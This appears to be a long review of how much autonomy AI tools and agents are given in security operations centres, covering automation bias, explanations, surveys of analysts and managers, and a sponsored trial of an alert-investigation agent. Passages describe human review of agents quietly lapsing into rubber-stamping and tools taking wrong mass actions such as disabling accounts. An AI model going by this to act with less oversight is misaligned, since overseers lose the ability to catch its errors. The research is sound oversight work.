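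Bono's result still matters because much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of bias among experts doing their usual work than among online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task for performance-based pay, but wrong clearances still misled many of them.

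### Do explanations help people check, or persuade them?

A tool's explanation can give an analyst something to verify, or merely make the tool's verdict more convincing. If the explanation helps her check the verdict, she should accept more of the tool's correct verdicts and fewer of its wrong ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions using a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. When the system gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with its correct answers from 67% to 78%. Explanations also raised agreement with its wrong answers. Links to sources reduced over-reliance, as did contradictions within an explanation. One response contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.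 Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained such contradictions, so readers couldn't rely on them to spot errors.

A later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a similar imbalance. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, which was useful because people had been rejecting good advice. But explanations did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them).

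The main comparison in alert triage is *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, in which Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked 12 analysts and 12 graduate students to judge alerts with four styles of explanation. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence display, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with statements of what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with a confidence display that people could expand into a rationale. Written rationales were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The study leaves open how analysts come to trust or distrust a tool.

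Everyone in the experiment was given an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four styles was better than none. Its "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire that measured how much people trusted the tool, not whether they trusted it at the right times. Rajhans still recommends written rationales as the main style for junior analysts, the group most likely to over-trust those rationales. The expandable display, or the statements of what would change the verdict, would be a safer default for juniors.

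Explanations seem most useful when they make checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that links each claim to the relevant log entry should therefore help more than a well-written paragraph. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, so rejecting a verdict should take no more clicks than accepting it.

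*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) tested explanations on a related task, reviewing possible flaws in software. The explanations pointed to the relevant lines of code and let people follow the data through the program. Participants found the results easier to act on, but their trust ratings didn't change. Two said the annotations made the work easier without making the assessment more believable. This is a good result for a security tool, because the aim is to help people judge a verdict rather than to make them like it.

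Another approach is to delay the verdict or leave it out. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, but *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying recommendations can make experienced analysts rely on a tool too little. ContextBuddy, an assistant for investigating alerts, instead presents evidence for and against each type of attack and recommends none. The analyst has no verdict to accept, though the tool's choice of evidence can still mislead her.

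## Which levels do analysts and security managers want?

An analyst can trust a tool and still dislike the level of automation it runs at, perhaps because she has to approve a hundred correct recommendations a day. Researchers disagree about which levels people want. In the largest survey, analysts wanted either to do the work themselves or to automate it completely, but security managers and software developers also found uses for the levels in between. A SOC that starts at the "action with approval" level, as many Darktrace customers do, may be choosing one its analysts don't want.

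### The survey of 720 analysts

*Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about whether people or automation should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. It reports that analysts favoured entirely human or fully automated processes and had little desire for collaboration between people and automation.

A sample of 720 is large for this field. If it were random, a share near one half would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, compared with about 19 for a sample of 27. Tilbury and Flowerday analysed the answers with partial least squares structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly attitudes predict one another. For example, it could show that analysts who want people to handle one stage tend to want the same at the next. But a simple count of the answers is the best evidence for a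 dichotomy, which is a claim about how many people want each level.

They advise SOCs to introduce automation gradually, to encourage acceptance. But if analysts dislike the intermediate levels, raising automation one level at a time would make them work at those levels. A SOC could avoid this by moving one task at a time straight from manual control to full automation.

### What security managers wanted for each task

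For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts between November 2023 and January 2024. Most were managers, including 16 chief information security officers (CISOs), and nearly all worked for organisations in Switzerland. The interviewers explained five levels of automation, then discussed with each expert which level would suit their tasks.

Roch and colleagues used the experts' answers to build a framework for deciding how much a tool may do alone. The experts considered whether the task suited the abilities of AI or of a person, and how urgent it was. Their trust in the tool depended on whether people could oversee it, what experience they had had with it, and how well they could understand its results. The task and their trust then shaped how they saw the risks and benefits. They judged the risks by the chance of an error, how much damage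 it could do, and whether anyone could reverse it, and the benefit by what AI could achieve that a person could not.

This is close to the threshold rule F ÷ (F + D) in words. Damage and reversibility determine F, the harm from acting wrongly, and urgency determines D, the harm from waiting. The framework has no weights, so it doesn't settle cases where the factors conflict, such as fast-moving ransomware on a hospital server. It also leaves out the user's self-confidence, because Roch and colleagues assume that security experts always have plenty, though an analyst in her first month may not. Salikutluk and colleagues include self-confidence in a framework for people working beside a physical AI agent.

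The experts tended to place these kinds of task at each level:

| Level of automation | Kind of task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Requires personal responsibility, context or creativity | Assessing risks, writing security policies |
| Action with approval | Suits AI and isn't urgent, but could have far-reaching consequences | Patching software flaws, isolating infected computers after an incident |
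| Action with veto | Has far-reaching consequences that are hard to reverse | Managing data storage |
| Full automation, with a report afterwards | Urgent, with consequences that people can limit or reverse | Configuring firewalls, analysing logs |
| Full automation, without a report | Routine, with minimal consequences | Assigning user privileges, detecting malware |

The experts seemed to have trouble understanding action with veto or applying it to their work. The only example for that level is storage management, and the level is a strange choice for irreversible actions. If nobody objects in time, the tool permanently deletes the data, so requiring approval would be safer. The experts said they wanted "at least" a veto for such tasks, but they may have been thinking of a general right to intervene rather than a tool that acts unless someone objects.

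Some other placements are debatable. Isolating infected computers counts as not urgent, although one interviewee pointed out that ransomware can break out less than an hour after the first infection. Assigning user privileges counts as having minimal consequences, but giving the wrong account administrator rights could expose the whole network.

Seven of the 27 said they didn't trust AI, and many of the others trusted it only under certain conditions. One of the seven, a security architect, doubted that a tool acting alone would avoid unnecessary damage. He was also the interviewee who warned about the speed of ransomware, so he saw why a tool might need to act quickly even though he didn't trust it. Several experts said they would treat a tool like a new employee, starting it on minor tasks under close supervision and giving it more freedom as it proved reliable.

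Most of this was hypothetical, because the experts used AI for few of their daily tasks. Only one expert had an operational role. The interviews are good evidence of how managers reason about levels but, as Roch and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show how common each preference is.

### Similar studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with a new sample of analysts. The closest newer study is by Thurner and colleagues, who interviewed 25 people between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and CISOs, and three people who test defences by attacking them. Most wanted language models to assist with triage rather than automate it, which is an intermediate level of automation.

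The analysts disagreed about automated response. One considered it too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. This resembles the split that Tilbury and Flowerday describe, but only a few people expressed a view. Thurner and colleagues recruited people with experience of language models and had them draw an ideal workflow that used one, so people who wanted no automation at all were unlikely to be represented.

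In the largest newer study, *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 software developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work. Three language models then sorted 1,535 written answers into the five levels, from manual control to full automation, by the highest level each answer allowed. Two researchers checked a sample and closely agreed with the results.

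Of these answers, 74% allowed no more than action with approval, 10% allowed action with veto and 16% allowed full automation. The median was action with approval. At most half the answers can lie below the median, so at least 24% must have been at that level, compared with 16% at full automation. The developers therefore had no general dislike of the middle levels, although few of them chose action with veto.

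However, people may allow more automation than they would like. Developers' situation also differs from that of SOC analysts, because code can usually wait for review, whereas an intruder can continue an attack while analysts review an alert.

Recruiting enough analysts to repeat the survey would be difficult. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) collected answers from six SOC professionals and tested whether language models could stand in for them. The models' answers varied less than the professionals' and drifted towards the middle of the scale. Simulated analysts would therefore be a particularly poor way to check for a dichotomy, because their answers would tend to hide it. Newer models than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, might do better, but someone would have to compare them with real analysts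 first.

### Averages that hide a split

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers summarise answers. Suppose that 100 analysts choose a level from 1 (manual control) to 5 (full automation). These three teams have the same average:

| Team | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
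| Opinions vary evenly | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Two camps | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3 | 2 |

In the team with two camps, the average is (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3, or action with approval. A manager who saw only the average and chose level 3 as a compromise would give all 100 analysts a level they don't want. She could detect the disagreement from the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, but a count of the answers at each level is clearer.

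Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, had 1,500 US workers rate 844 tasks. "Equal partnership", the middle of their five levels, was the dominant choice in 45.2% of the 104 occupations. But they averaged the ratings for each task, so disagreement between workers could look like a shared preference for the middle level. When workers rated how much they wanted AI to do a task for them, about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more out of 5 and 6% averaged 2 or less. The other 87% or so fell in between, and workers may have disagreed about some of those.

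The question about partnership also asked how much collaboration a task would need for good results. Someone could believe a task requires close collaboration but not enjoy working that way. Shao and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against a dichotomy among analysts.

Averaging can also hide a split within one person. An analyst who wants to do half her tasks manually and fully automate the rest also averages 3. Tilbury and Flowerday's dichotomy could mean that analysts fall into two camps, or that they agree with one another but want full automation at one stage and human handling at the other. If they agree about each stage, a SOC can satisfy everyone by setting a level for each type of task. If they form two camps, any fixed level will annoy one of them, and the SOC might do better to let analysts choose their own settings.

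Comparing each analyst's answers for the two stages would show which it is. Among the developers, lasting personal differences mattered a great deal. The type of task, the developers' opinions of it, and traits such as risk tolerance together explained about 7% of the variation in the level of automation they accepted. Allowing each developer a personal baseline raised this to 49%.

Averages can't explain the whole disagreement, because Choudhuri and colleagues counted the answers at each level and still found many in the middle.

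### Other possible explanations

Five other explanations are plausible, and each predicts something that researchers could test:

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and analysts want different things | Managers choose the middle and analysts choose the ends | Ask both groups in the same SOCs the same questions |
| People answer differently about whole stages and single tasks | Analysts choose the ends for a stage, but the middle for some tasks within it | Ask half the analysts about stages and half about tasks, at random |
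| People misjudge levels they haven't used | Analysts like the middle more after working there | Ask the same analysts before and after they try each level |
| People who approve an action take the blame for it | Approval becomes more popular when analysts don't answer for the tool's errors | Randomly vary who is responsible in the question |
| Approving takes too much work | Approval becomes more popular when checking is quick | Randomly vary how long a check takes |

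One survey as large as Tilbury and Flowerday's could run several of these tests at once. With about 290 analysts in each randomly chosen group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who choose approval. The survey should describe each level by what happens if the analyst doesn't respond, because Roch's interviewees had so much trouble with the veto.

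Managers seem to want higher levels of automation than analysts do. In a survey by the vendor Exabeam, 38% of executives but only 10% of analysts would let AI complete tasks independently, according to ITPro's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams*. The CISOs whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed called automation essential because of the number of alerts. But this difference between managers and analysts doesn't explain why analysts would avoid the middle levels, and several analysts in that study also favoured assistance.

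Analysts and managers may not have the same tools in mind. In a vendor survey, Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, 18% of executives but 9% of threat analysts said that AI in their SOC could act independently. In another vendor survey, Abnormal AI's *Human-Centered AI*, 80% of analysts believed that autonomous SOCs would soon be the norm, but that does not mean they wanted them.

Tilbury and Flowerday asked about two stages of incident response, while Roch and colleagues examined individual tasks and found uses for all five levels. A SOC that fully automates detection and leaves the whole response to people uses the highest level of automation for one stage and the lowest for the other, though its work as a whole is partly automated.

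The wording of a question could, however, push answers toward either the extremes or the middle. Suppose an analyst wants full automation for nine response tasks and manual control for a tenth. She might answer "fully automated" for the whole stage because that is nearly right, or choose a middle level to reflect the mix. The difference in wording is a good reason not to compare the two studies directly, but we can't predict a dichotomy from it without further assumptions.

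In Cassenti and colleagues' experiment, the group using decision support reported more trust than the other groups did, but only after working at that level, and each participant tried only one level of automation. Most analysts may not have used a good intermediate tool. The review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) found that research concentrates on automating or assisting analysts' work, and that genuine collaboration between analysts and AI has largely not been achieved.

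Experience with AI might, however, lead people to want more than a middle level of automation. Developers with more experience of AI were more willing to let it act without prior approval. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 289 US adults, found that people who had already used AI for an everyday task wanted more automation of it. Neither study shows that using AI caused these preferences, because people who like automation are probably the first to try it. Wheeler's respondents also often wanted to keep some oversight or the final say, even when AI did much of the work.

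**Blame for errors.** One CISO in Thurner's study wondered whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible for a language model's mistake. Having to approve the tool's decisions could be the worst arrangement for an analyst, because she answers for a decision that the tool made. She controls what she answers for when she does the work herself, and she can argue that the decision wasn't hers when the tool acts alone.

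The developers' answers support half of this argument. One said of code review that approving a change "puts my name on it". Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI go beyond advice, but the effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in accountability would lower a developer's chance of allowing it from 60% to about 55%. Accountability had no significant effect on whether developers would let AI act without their prior approval, so there is no sign that fear of blame drives people towards full automation. Some of Thurner's interviewees even thought that sharing a decision with AI makes analysts feel less accountable, which would make the middle levels more comfortable.

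**The work of approving.** Suppose that an analyst needs m minutes to handle an alert by hand and c minutes to check the tool's answer, and that the tool is wrong in a share e of cases, which she then has to handle herself. Approval takes an average of

c + e × m

minutes per alert, and saves time only if c is less than (1 − e) × m. If handling an alert takes 10 minutes and the tool is wrong one time in ten, a 9-minute check saves nothing. A 2-minute check brings the average down to 3 minutes.

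This could lead analysts to prefer either full automation or manual work, even if they don't object to sharing work with a tool. For routine alerts, full automation saves all the time they would have spent, and mistakes do little harm. For serious alerts, checking the tool's work properly may mean repeating the investigation, so analysts might as well do it themselves. They would then want to approve a tool's actions mainly when mistakes could do serious harm but checks are quick, as when a tool proposes to isolate a server and one phone call to its owner can settle whether to go ahead.

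This explanation fits the evidence best of the five. Roch's interviewees didn't want reports on routine actions because they would have too much to read, and Roch and colleagues warn that requiring approval for everything would cancel much of the benefit of automation. Developers facing more demanding tasks were more willing to give up prior approval, but this effect was also small. A one-standard-deviation increase in demands would raise the chance that a developer was willing from 26% to about 30%.

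Analysts may also stop reviewing carefully over time. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that people skip a review once because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, and the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. An analyst who has seen this happen might reasonably think approval differs little from full automation, except that it takes more clicks. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents that manage computer networks, recommends avoiding repeated requests that contain little information, because they encourage people to approve by routine. It found no study that focused mainly on following the operators of such an agent over a long period, so it is unclear how quickly careful approval turns into habit.

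## How do security teams use AI agents in 2026, and with what results?

Most SOCs now use AI in some form, but only a minority let it investigate alerts alone, and fewer still seem to let it respond to them alone. The newest tools are AI agents, which usually use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks such as investigating an alert. People who work with AI tools mostly like them, and a randomised study found that analysts with an agent were faster and more accurate. However, companies that sell such tools paid for much of this evidence, and very little of it compares levels of automation.

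### How much autonomy SOCs grant

Survey results depend heavily on whether the question was about AI in general or about agents. The table gives figures from the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), Security Arsenal's *AI in Security Operations 2026* (2026) and Palmer's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (2026).

| Who asked | Who answered | Result |
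|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute, a training organisation, with sponsors | 444 SOC analysts, administrators and managers | 79% use AI or machine learning tools; 36% have built them into a defined workflow |
| Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs | More than 250 security professionals | 40% use AI every day, 56% are testing it and 4% have no plans to |
| Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence | Security teams; Palmer gives no number | 25% use AI agents for defence, 20% are piloting them, 35% are considering them and 20% have no plans to |

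A survey by Dropzone AI, which sells an agent that investigates alerts, found more use of AI than Flashpoint did. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents used AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations.

An agent may investigate without supervision but still leave the response to a person. According to Palmer, teams use or pilot agents for tasks ranging from looking up information to blocking network addresses. Some teams also allow automated actions that directly affect security operations, though many are wary of this. Palmer doesn't report how many would let an agent isolate a server without approval.

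Boughton and Reid, who have no product to sell, found a similar distinction between analysis and action. Their paper, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, surveyed 58 security professionals, mostly through LinkedIn, about AI, mainly machine learning. Only 19% highly trusted AI's recommendations, and another 34% partly trusted them. One respondent wrote, "I trust it for correlation, not for action." Lack of training may partly explain the low trust, since 57% had received no formal training in AI.

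Security teams are lukewarm about the results. Cybersensus describes a survey of about 200 SOCs, conducted between January and March 2026 for the SOC-CMM maturity report, in which 10% said AI had delivered excellent value and 19% said good value. Cybersensus treats the other 71% as bad news, but that group includes SOCs that got some value as well as those that got none. The survey also closed before the stronger models of late 2026 came out.

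Swimlane's *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* makes a similar unsupported inference. In that survey, 63% of organisations reported shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats, and Swimlane, which sells security automation, concludes that only 37% trust it. Someone can know a tool's faults and still trust it for the jobs it does well, as calibrated trust requires.

### General IT operations

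In October 2026 several news outlets reported a Riverbed survey finding that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. The figure is about running IT systems in general, not security. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports the finding as organisations not wanting AI to make operational decisions without a person's approval. Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring networks and applications, surveyed 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries, according to *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026).

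The figure is hard to apply to a SOC, where waiting an hour may give an intruder time to reach other machines. An IT team that takes an hour to approve a software update usually loses only that hour.

Riverbed's survey and one by Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment, probably disagree much less than their headlines suggest. Of Cisco's 1,396 respondents, 80% accepted high or full AI autonomy on working networks. They also wanted approval gates and ways to override the AI, so "high autonomy" evidently included some action with approval. Only 24% endorsed full autonomy with no human oversight, close to the 23% in Riverbed's survey who didn't report hesitation about AI acting without approval. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

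### Satisfaction, skills and entry-level jobs

Swimlane surveyed 500 security workers in the US and UK in August and September 2026, all at organisations that already used AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 88% said AI had made them more satisfied with their jobs. Two likely reasons are that they spent less time on repetitive work, as 43% said, and had more time for complex threats, as 35% said.

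SOC staff's satisfaction was almost unrelated to whether they felt AI helped them learn. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 62% said AI helped them develop their skills, and 92% of this group were more satisfied. Of the 24% (about 120 people) who said AI limited their skills, 91% were also more satisfied. A manager who measures only satisfaction would miss the analysts who are falling behind. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) advises SOCs to ask about skills separately for this reason.

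Asking analysts about their skills may not be enough either. In the survey, 92% were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but in Bono's trial, 46% of professional analysts missed a malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. The survey respondents may have had other kinds of recommendation in mind, and a person who usually spots errors can still miss one. Still, the gap is a good reason to test analysts on planted mistakes as well.

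Among Swimlane's respondents, 47% expected the profession to become harder to enter, with 37% expecting higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10% expecting juniors to have fewer chances to gain experience. Another 41% expected new specialised jobs in checking and coordinating AI, and only 1% expected the career path to stay largely the same.

These are predictions from people who already have jobs. The survey couldn't reach people who had looked for a first SOC job and failed to find one, so it can't show whether entry-level hiring has fallen. Muncaster also cites a 2025 Abnormal AI report that found 44% of SOCs planned to move tier 1 analysts into tier 2 and 3 roles. That is good for current juniors, but we can't conclude from it whether SOCs will hire anyone to replace them.

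The concern about training is better supported than the predictions about jobs. Junior analysts have traditionally learned what normal activity looks like by working through the same dull cases many times, and agents take over those cases first. Zorz concludes that someone will have to deliberately replace that practice. One inexpensive way would be to have juniors investigate a random sample of the alerts the agent has closed, without seeing its verdicts. This would also give the SOC an independent audit of the agent.

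### Leaders and front-line analysts

When surveys ask leaders and practitioners the same question, the leaders give the more favourable answer:

| Statement | Survey | Leaders who agree | Practitioners who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is extensively deployed in our security work | Swimlane | 74% | 49% |
| AI lets me manage more security activities | Swimlane | 52% | 36% |
| Management pays close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC | SANS Institute | 59% | 32% |

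Swimlane's leaders and practitioners worked for different organisations, so some of the difference could arise because the leaders' companies had adopted more AI. The SANS figures suggest that leaders may also view their SOCs more favourably whatever the question. They compare 69 senior executives with the 444 respondents in the main survey on a question unrelated to AI, and SANS Institute (2026) found the same gap every year that it asked.

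*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Riverbed's survey of IT operations, technical specialists favoured human supervision more than business and IT leaders did. The Exabeam survey found the same pattern in security, where more executives than analysts were willing to let AI complete tasks independently. The people who run the tools see more of the tools' mistakes, which may make them more cautious. They also have more reason to fear for their jobs, and none of these surveys can separate the two motives.

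### A randomised study of an AI agent

The best-known evidence that agents help analysts is *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes secure cloud computing. In July and August 2025, the CSA randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to work with or without Dropzone AI's agent. Each person investigated two simulated alerts that a SOC had already escalated, one about access to files stored in Amazon's cloud and the other about failed logins to a Microsoft account system. The "manual" group worked without the AI agent but still had two standard security products.

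The table combines results from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) with average times from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*.

| Result | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, storage alert | 97% | 68% |
| Correct conclusion, login alert | 85% | 63% |
| Average time, storage alert | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
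| Average time, login alert | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Fall in completeness from first alert to second | 16% | 29% |
| Change in length of the steps people wrote down | +7% | −27% |
| Change in length of their written conclusions | −14% | −20% |

With 148 participants, accuracy gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the group without the agent, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 percentage points. The table's figures are more likely to be right, because they match the gains of 22 to 29 points the CSA itself announced.

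Accuracy meant correctly deciding whether an alert needed further action. Two alerts are too few to show much about the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. If both needed action, an analyst who escalated everything would have had a perfect score.

Experts expected seven steps, and completeness was the number that a participant clearly covered. The CSA attributes the decline in completeness to fatigue and concludes that the agent helped people resist it. But the second alert may have been harder to cover fully. The group without the agent had also worked for about 183 minutes by the end, compared with 88 for the group with it, so the agent may have reduced fatigue only by shortening the work. That would still be useful, but two alerts are weak evidence about fatigue over a whole shift.

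Participants in both groups rated their confidence between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4, although the group without the agent was wrong about a third of the time. These ratings suggest that people are poor judges of their own accuracy. Virtualization Review takes them as a sign that the gains didn't come from over-reliance, but they are weaker evidence for that, because testing for over-reliance requires cases where the agent is wrong, as Bono's trial had.

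The CSA also reports that 94% of the people who used the agent viewed AI more positively afterwards. They already viewed it favourably beforehand, with an average rating of 8.3 out of 10. Dropzone AI adds that 88% found the agent helpful, 82% time-saving, 12% confusing and 6% overwhelming. It also reports that 53% would actively recommend the agent.

These percentages all match whole numbers of people out of 17: 16 is 94%, 15 is 88%, 14 is 82%, 9 is 53%, 2 is 12% and 1 is 6%. They can't have come from exactly half the sample, 74 people, because no whole number out of 74 rounds to 94%. Perhaps only 17 people gave this feedback, though a multiple such as 34 or 68 would also fit. Whatever the number, people in the other group never used the agent, so Dropzone AI's title overstates how many analysts gave an opinion of it.

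Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says the company, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence on the content. The Alliance's own staff analysed the data. This is better than a vendor testing its own product, but the study used only two alerts, so the choice of alerts matters a great deal, and a sponsor is more likely to pay for a test its product will pass.

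Participants reached the final conclusion themselves, so the study compares decision support only with work without an agent. The results give a SOC good reason to try an agent as an assistant, but not to prefer decision support to action with approval, or either of them to full automation.

### Evidence from working SOCs

An agent that works well in a three-hour exercise may still go unused in a real SOC. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students joined a multinational company's SOC for six months and built language-model tools with its staff. The 18 participants included analysts, the SOC director and members of neighbouring teams.

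The first version of one tool, which wrote searches of the company's logs, failed. The students had given it example searches mostly from a vendor's website, and it couldn't read the alert an analyst was working on, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work. The students then added a box for pasting in log entries and added the analysts' own searches to the examples. Analysts reported using the tool more after that, but management pressure may explain some of the change, because the SOC director had told them to contribute the examples.

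Another tool looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security platform. It was meant for action with approval, in which it would collect the data itself, draft an email to each computer's owner, and wait for an analyst to edit or send it. But the company's AI governance team had not approved the model's access to internal systems, so analysts kept supplying the data by hand. The level of automation depended less on anyone's trust or comfort than on what the tool had permission to read, which surveys about preferences would miss.

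The tools ran on models small enough for the company's limited hardware, so their early failures are weak evidence of how the best agents of 2026 perform. The study was an ethnography of one SOC, so it can't show how much time the tools saved. Its main lesson is that a tool's usefulness can depend as much on local data as on the quality of the model.

Hahn and colleagues also summarise a study by Singh and colleagues, which followed 45 analysts' use of GPT-4, a much older model, for ten months. The analysts used it mainly to interpret commands, scripts and system data, and rarely to tell them what to decide. They were free to choose how to use it and settled on something close to decision support, though a chat assistant offers little else.

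The other study, by Kramer and colleagues, comes closer to comparing levels of automation. It tested incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained mistakes, while analysts who worked with the model produced more readable and consistent summaries with less effort. This favours an intermediate level of automation for writing reports, where an analyst can check a draft against an incident she already knows. Triage is harder to check because the analyst doesn't yet know what happened.

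### The speed and cost of attacks

Advocates of higher automation argue that people are too slow. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that autonomous AI lets defenders find and fix threats at machine speed. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports that an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up, and that a thorough investigation takes another 75. A security expert in Roch's interviews warned that ransomware can break out less than an hour after the first infection.

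An agent that investigates every alert immediately would remove most of the 75 minutes, but if it needed approval to act, it would still have to wait for someone to pick up its request. If that took 55 minutes and the check took five, the response would come after an hour, which is half the original delay but still too late to stop the ransomware. Speed is therefore an argument for letting an agent isolate a computer without approval, as well as for letting it investigate.

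Attacks are also getting cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. Many criminal groups could afford a thousand attempts at that price. The network had no active defenders, so the test can't show whether an automated response would have stopped any of the runs.

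Faster attacks raise D, the harm done by waiting, which lowers the threshold F ÷ (F + D) at which a tool should act alone. If attacks also cost less to launch, they could make up a larger share of alerts. In the earlier calculation, with one attack per 1,000 alerts, full automation beat action with approval only if a miss did more harm than about 510 false alarms. With two per 1,000, the break-even point falls to about 255. Attacks' share of alerts would rise less if harmless alerts also increased.

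Without a tool, many alerts would not be investigated at all. Prophet Security's survey found that organisations leave about 28% of alerts uninvestigated, while Dropzone AI's put the figure at 55%. The size of this gap suggests that neither number is reliable, and both vendors benefit from a high one. But 60% of Prophet Security's respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. An agent that catches only half the attacks among these alerts is still an improvement, provided that its false alarms don't take analysts away from alerts more worth investigating.

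### Wrong actions also spread fast

The usual objection to automation is that it also speeds up mistakes. One of Flashpoint's respondents said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." Defender made this kind of mistake in Enriquez's test network when it disabled all 18 accounts.

Figures on how often this happens come mostly from outside security. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* describes a survey of 1,500 IT professionals in six countries by Ivanti, which sells IT management software. Of those surveyed, 68% had seen AI make errors that could have affected operations. This figure seems to combine the 52% whose teams caught the errors in time and the 16% who said some had slipped through. That 16% is nearly a quarter of those who had seen such errors. The survey counted people rather than errors, so it doesn't give an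 error rate, but it does show that human checks catch many mistakes and miss others.

The reply is strongest where a tool can repeat one mistake many times. An analyst who misreads a harmless software update as an attack might isolate one laptop before a colleague complains. A tool making the same mistake could isolate every laptop that receives the update. In the earlier example, wrongly isolating a laptop counted as a loss of 1, and waiting during a real attack counted as a loss of 20. If the tool isolates 200 laptops before anyone stops it, the loss is 200, as much as ten delayed responses to real attacks.

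A limit of ten isolations an hour would keep most of those laptops working and give an analyst time to notice the pattern. But if the update did contain ransomware, the limit would leave 190 laptops connected for the first hour.

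## Does changing the level with the situation work better than fixing it?

Nobody seems to have tested in security monitoring whether changing a tool's level of automation with the situation works better than fixing it. A SOC might raise the level when alerts surge, to gain speed when it is short of people while keeping human judgement the rest of the time. Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results, partly because some of the systems described as adaptive changed level on a timer or at unhelpful moments. There is better evidence about who should make the change. People seem to understand the situation better when the system suggests a new level than when it imposes one.

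### No direct test in security monitoring

A direct test would compare two groups of similar analysts using the same tool, one at a fixed level of automation and the other at a level that changes with the situation, and count the attacks each group caught. Emge and Cassenti's team kept each level fixed while people worked at it, and Mohsin and colleagues' port exercises had no fixed-level group. The AI assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* gave only decision support throughout.

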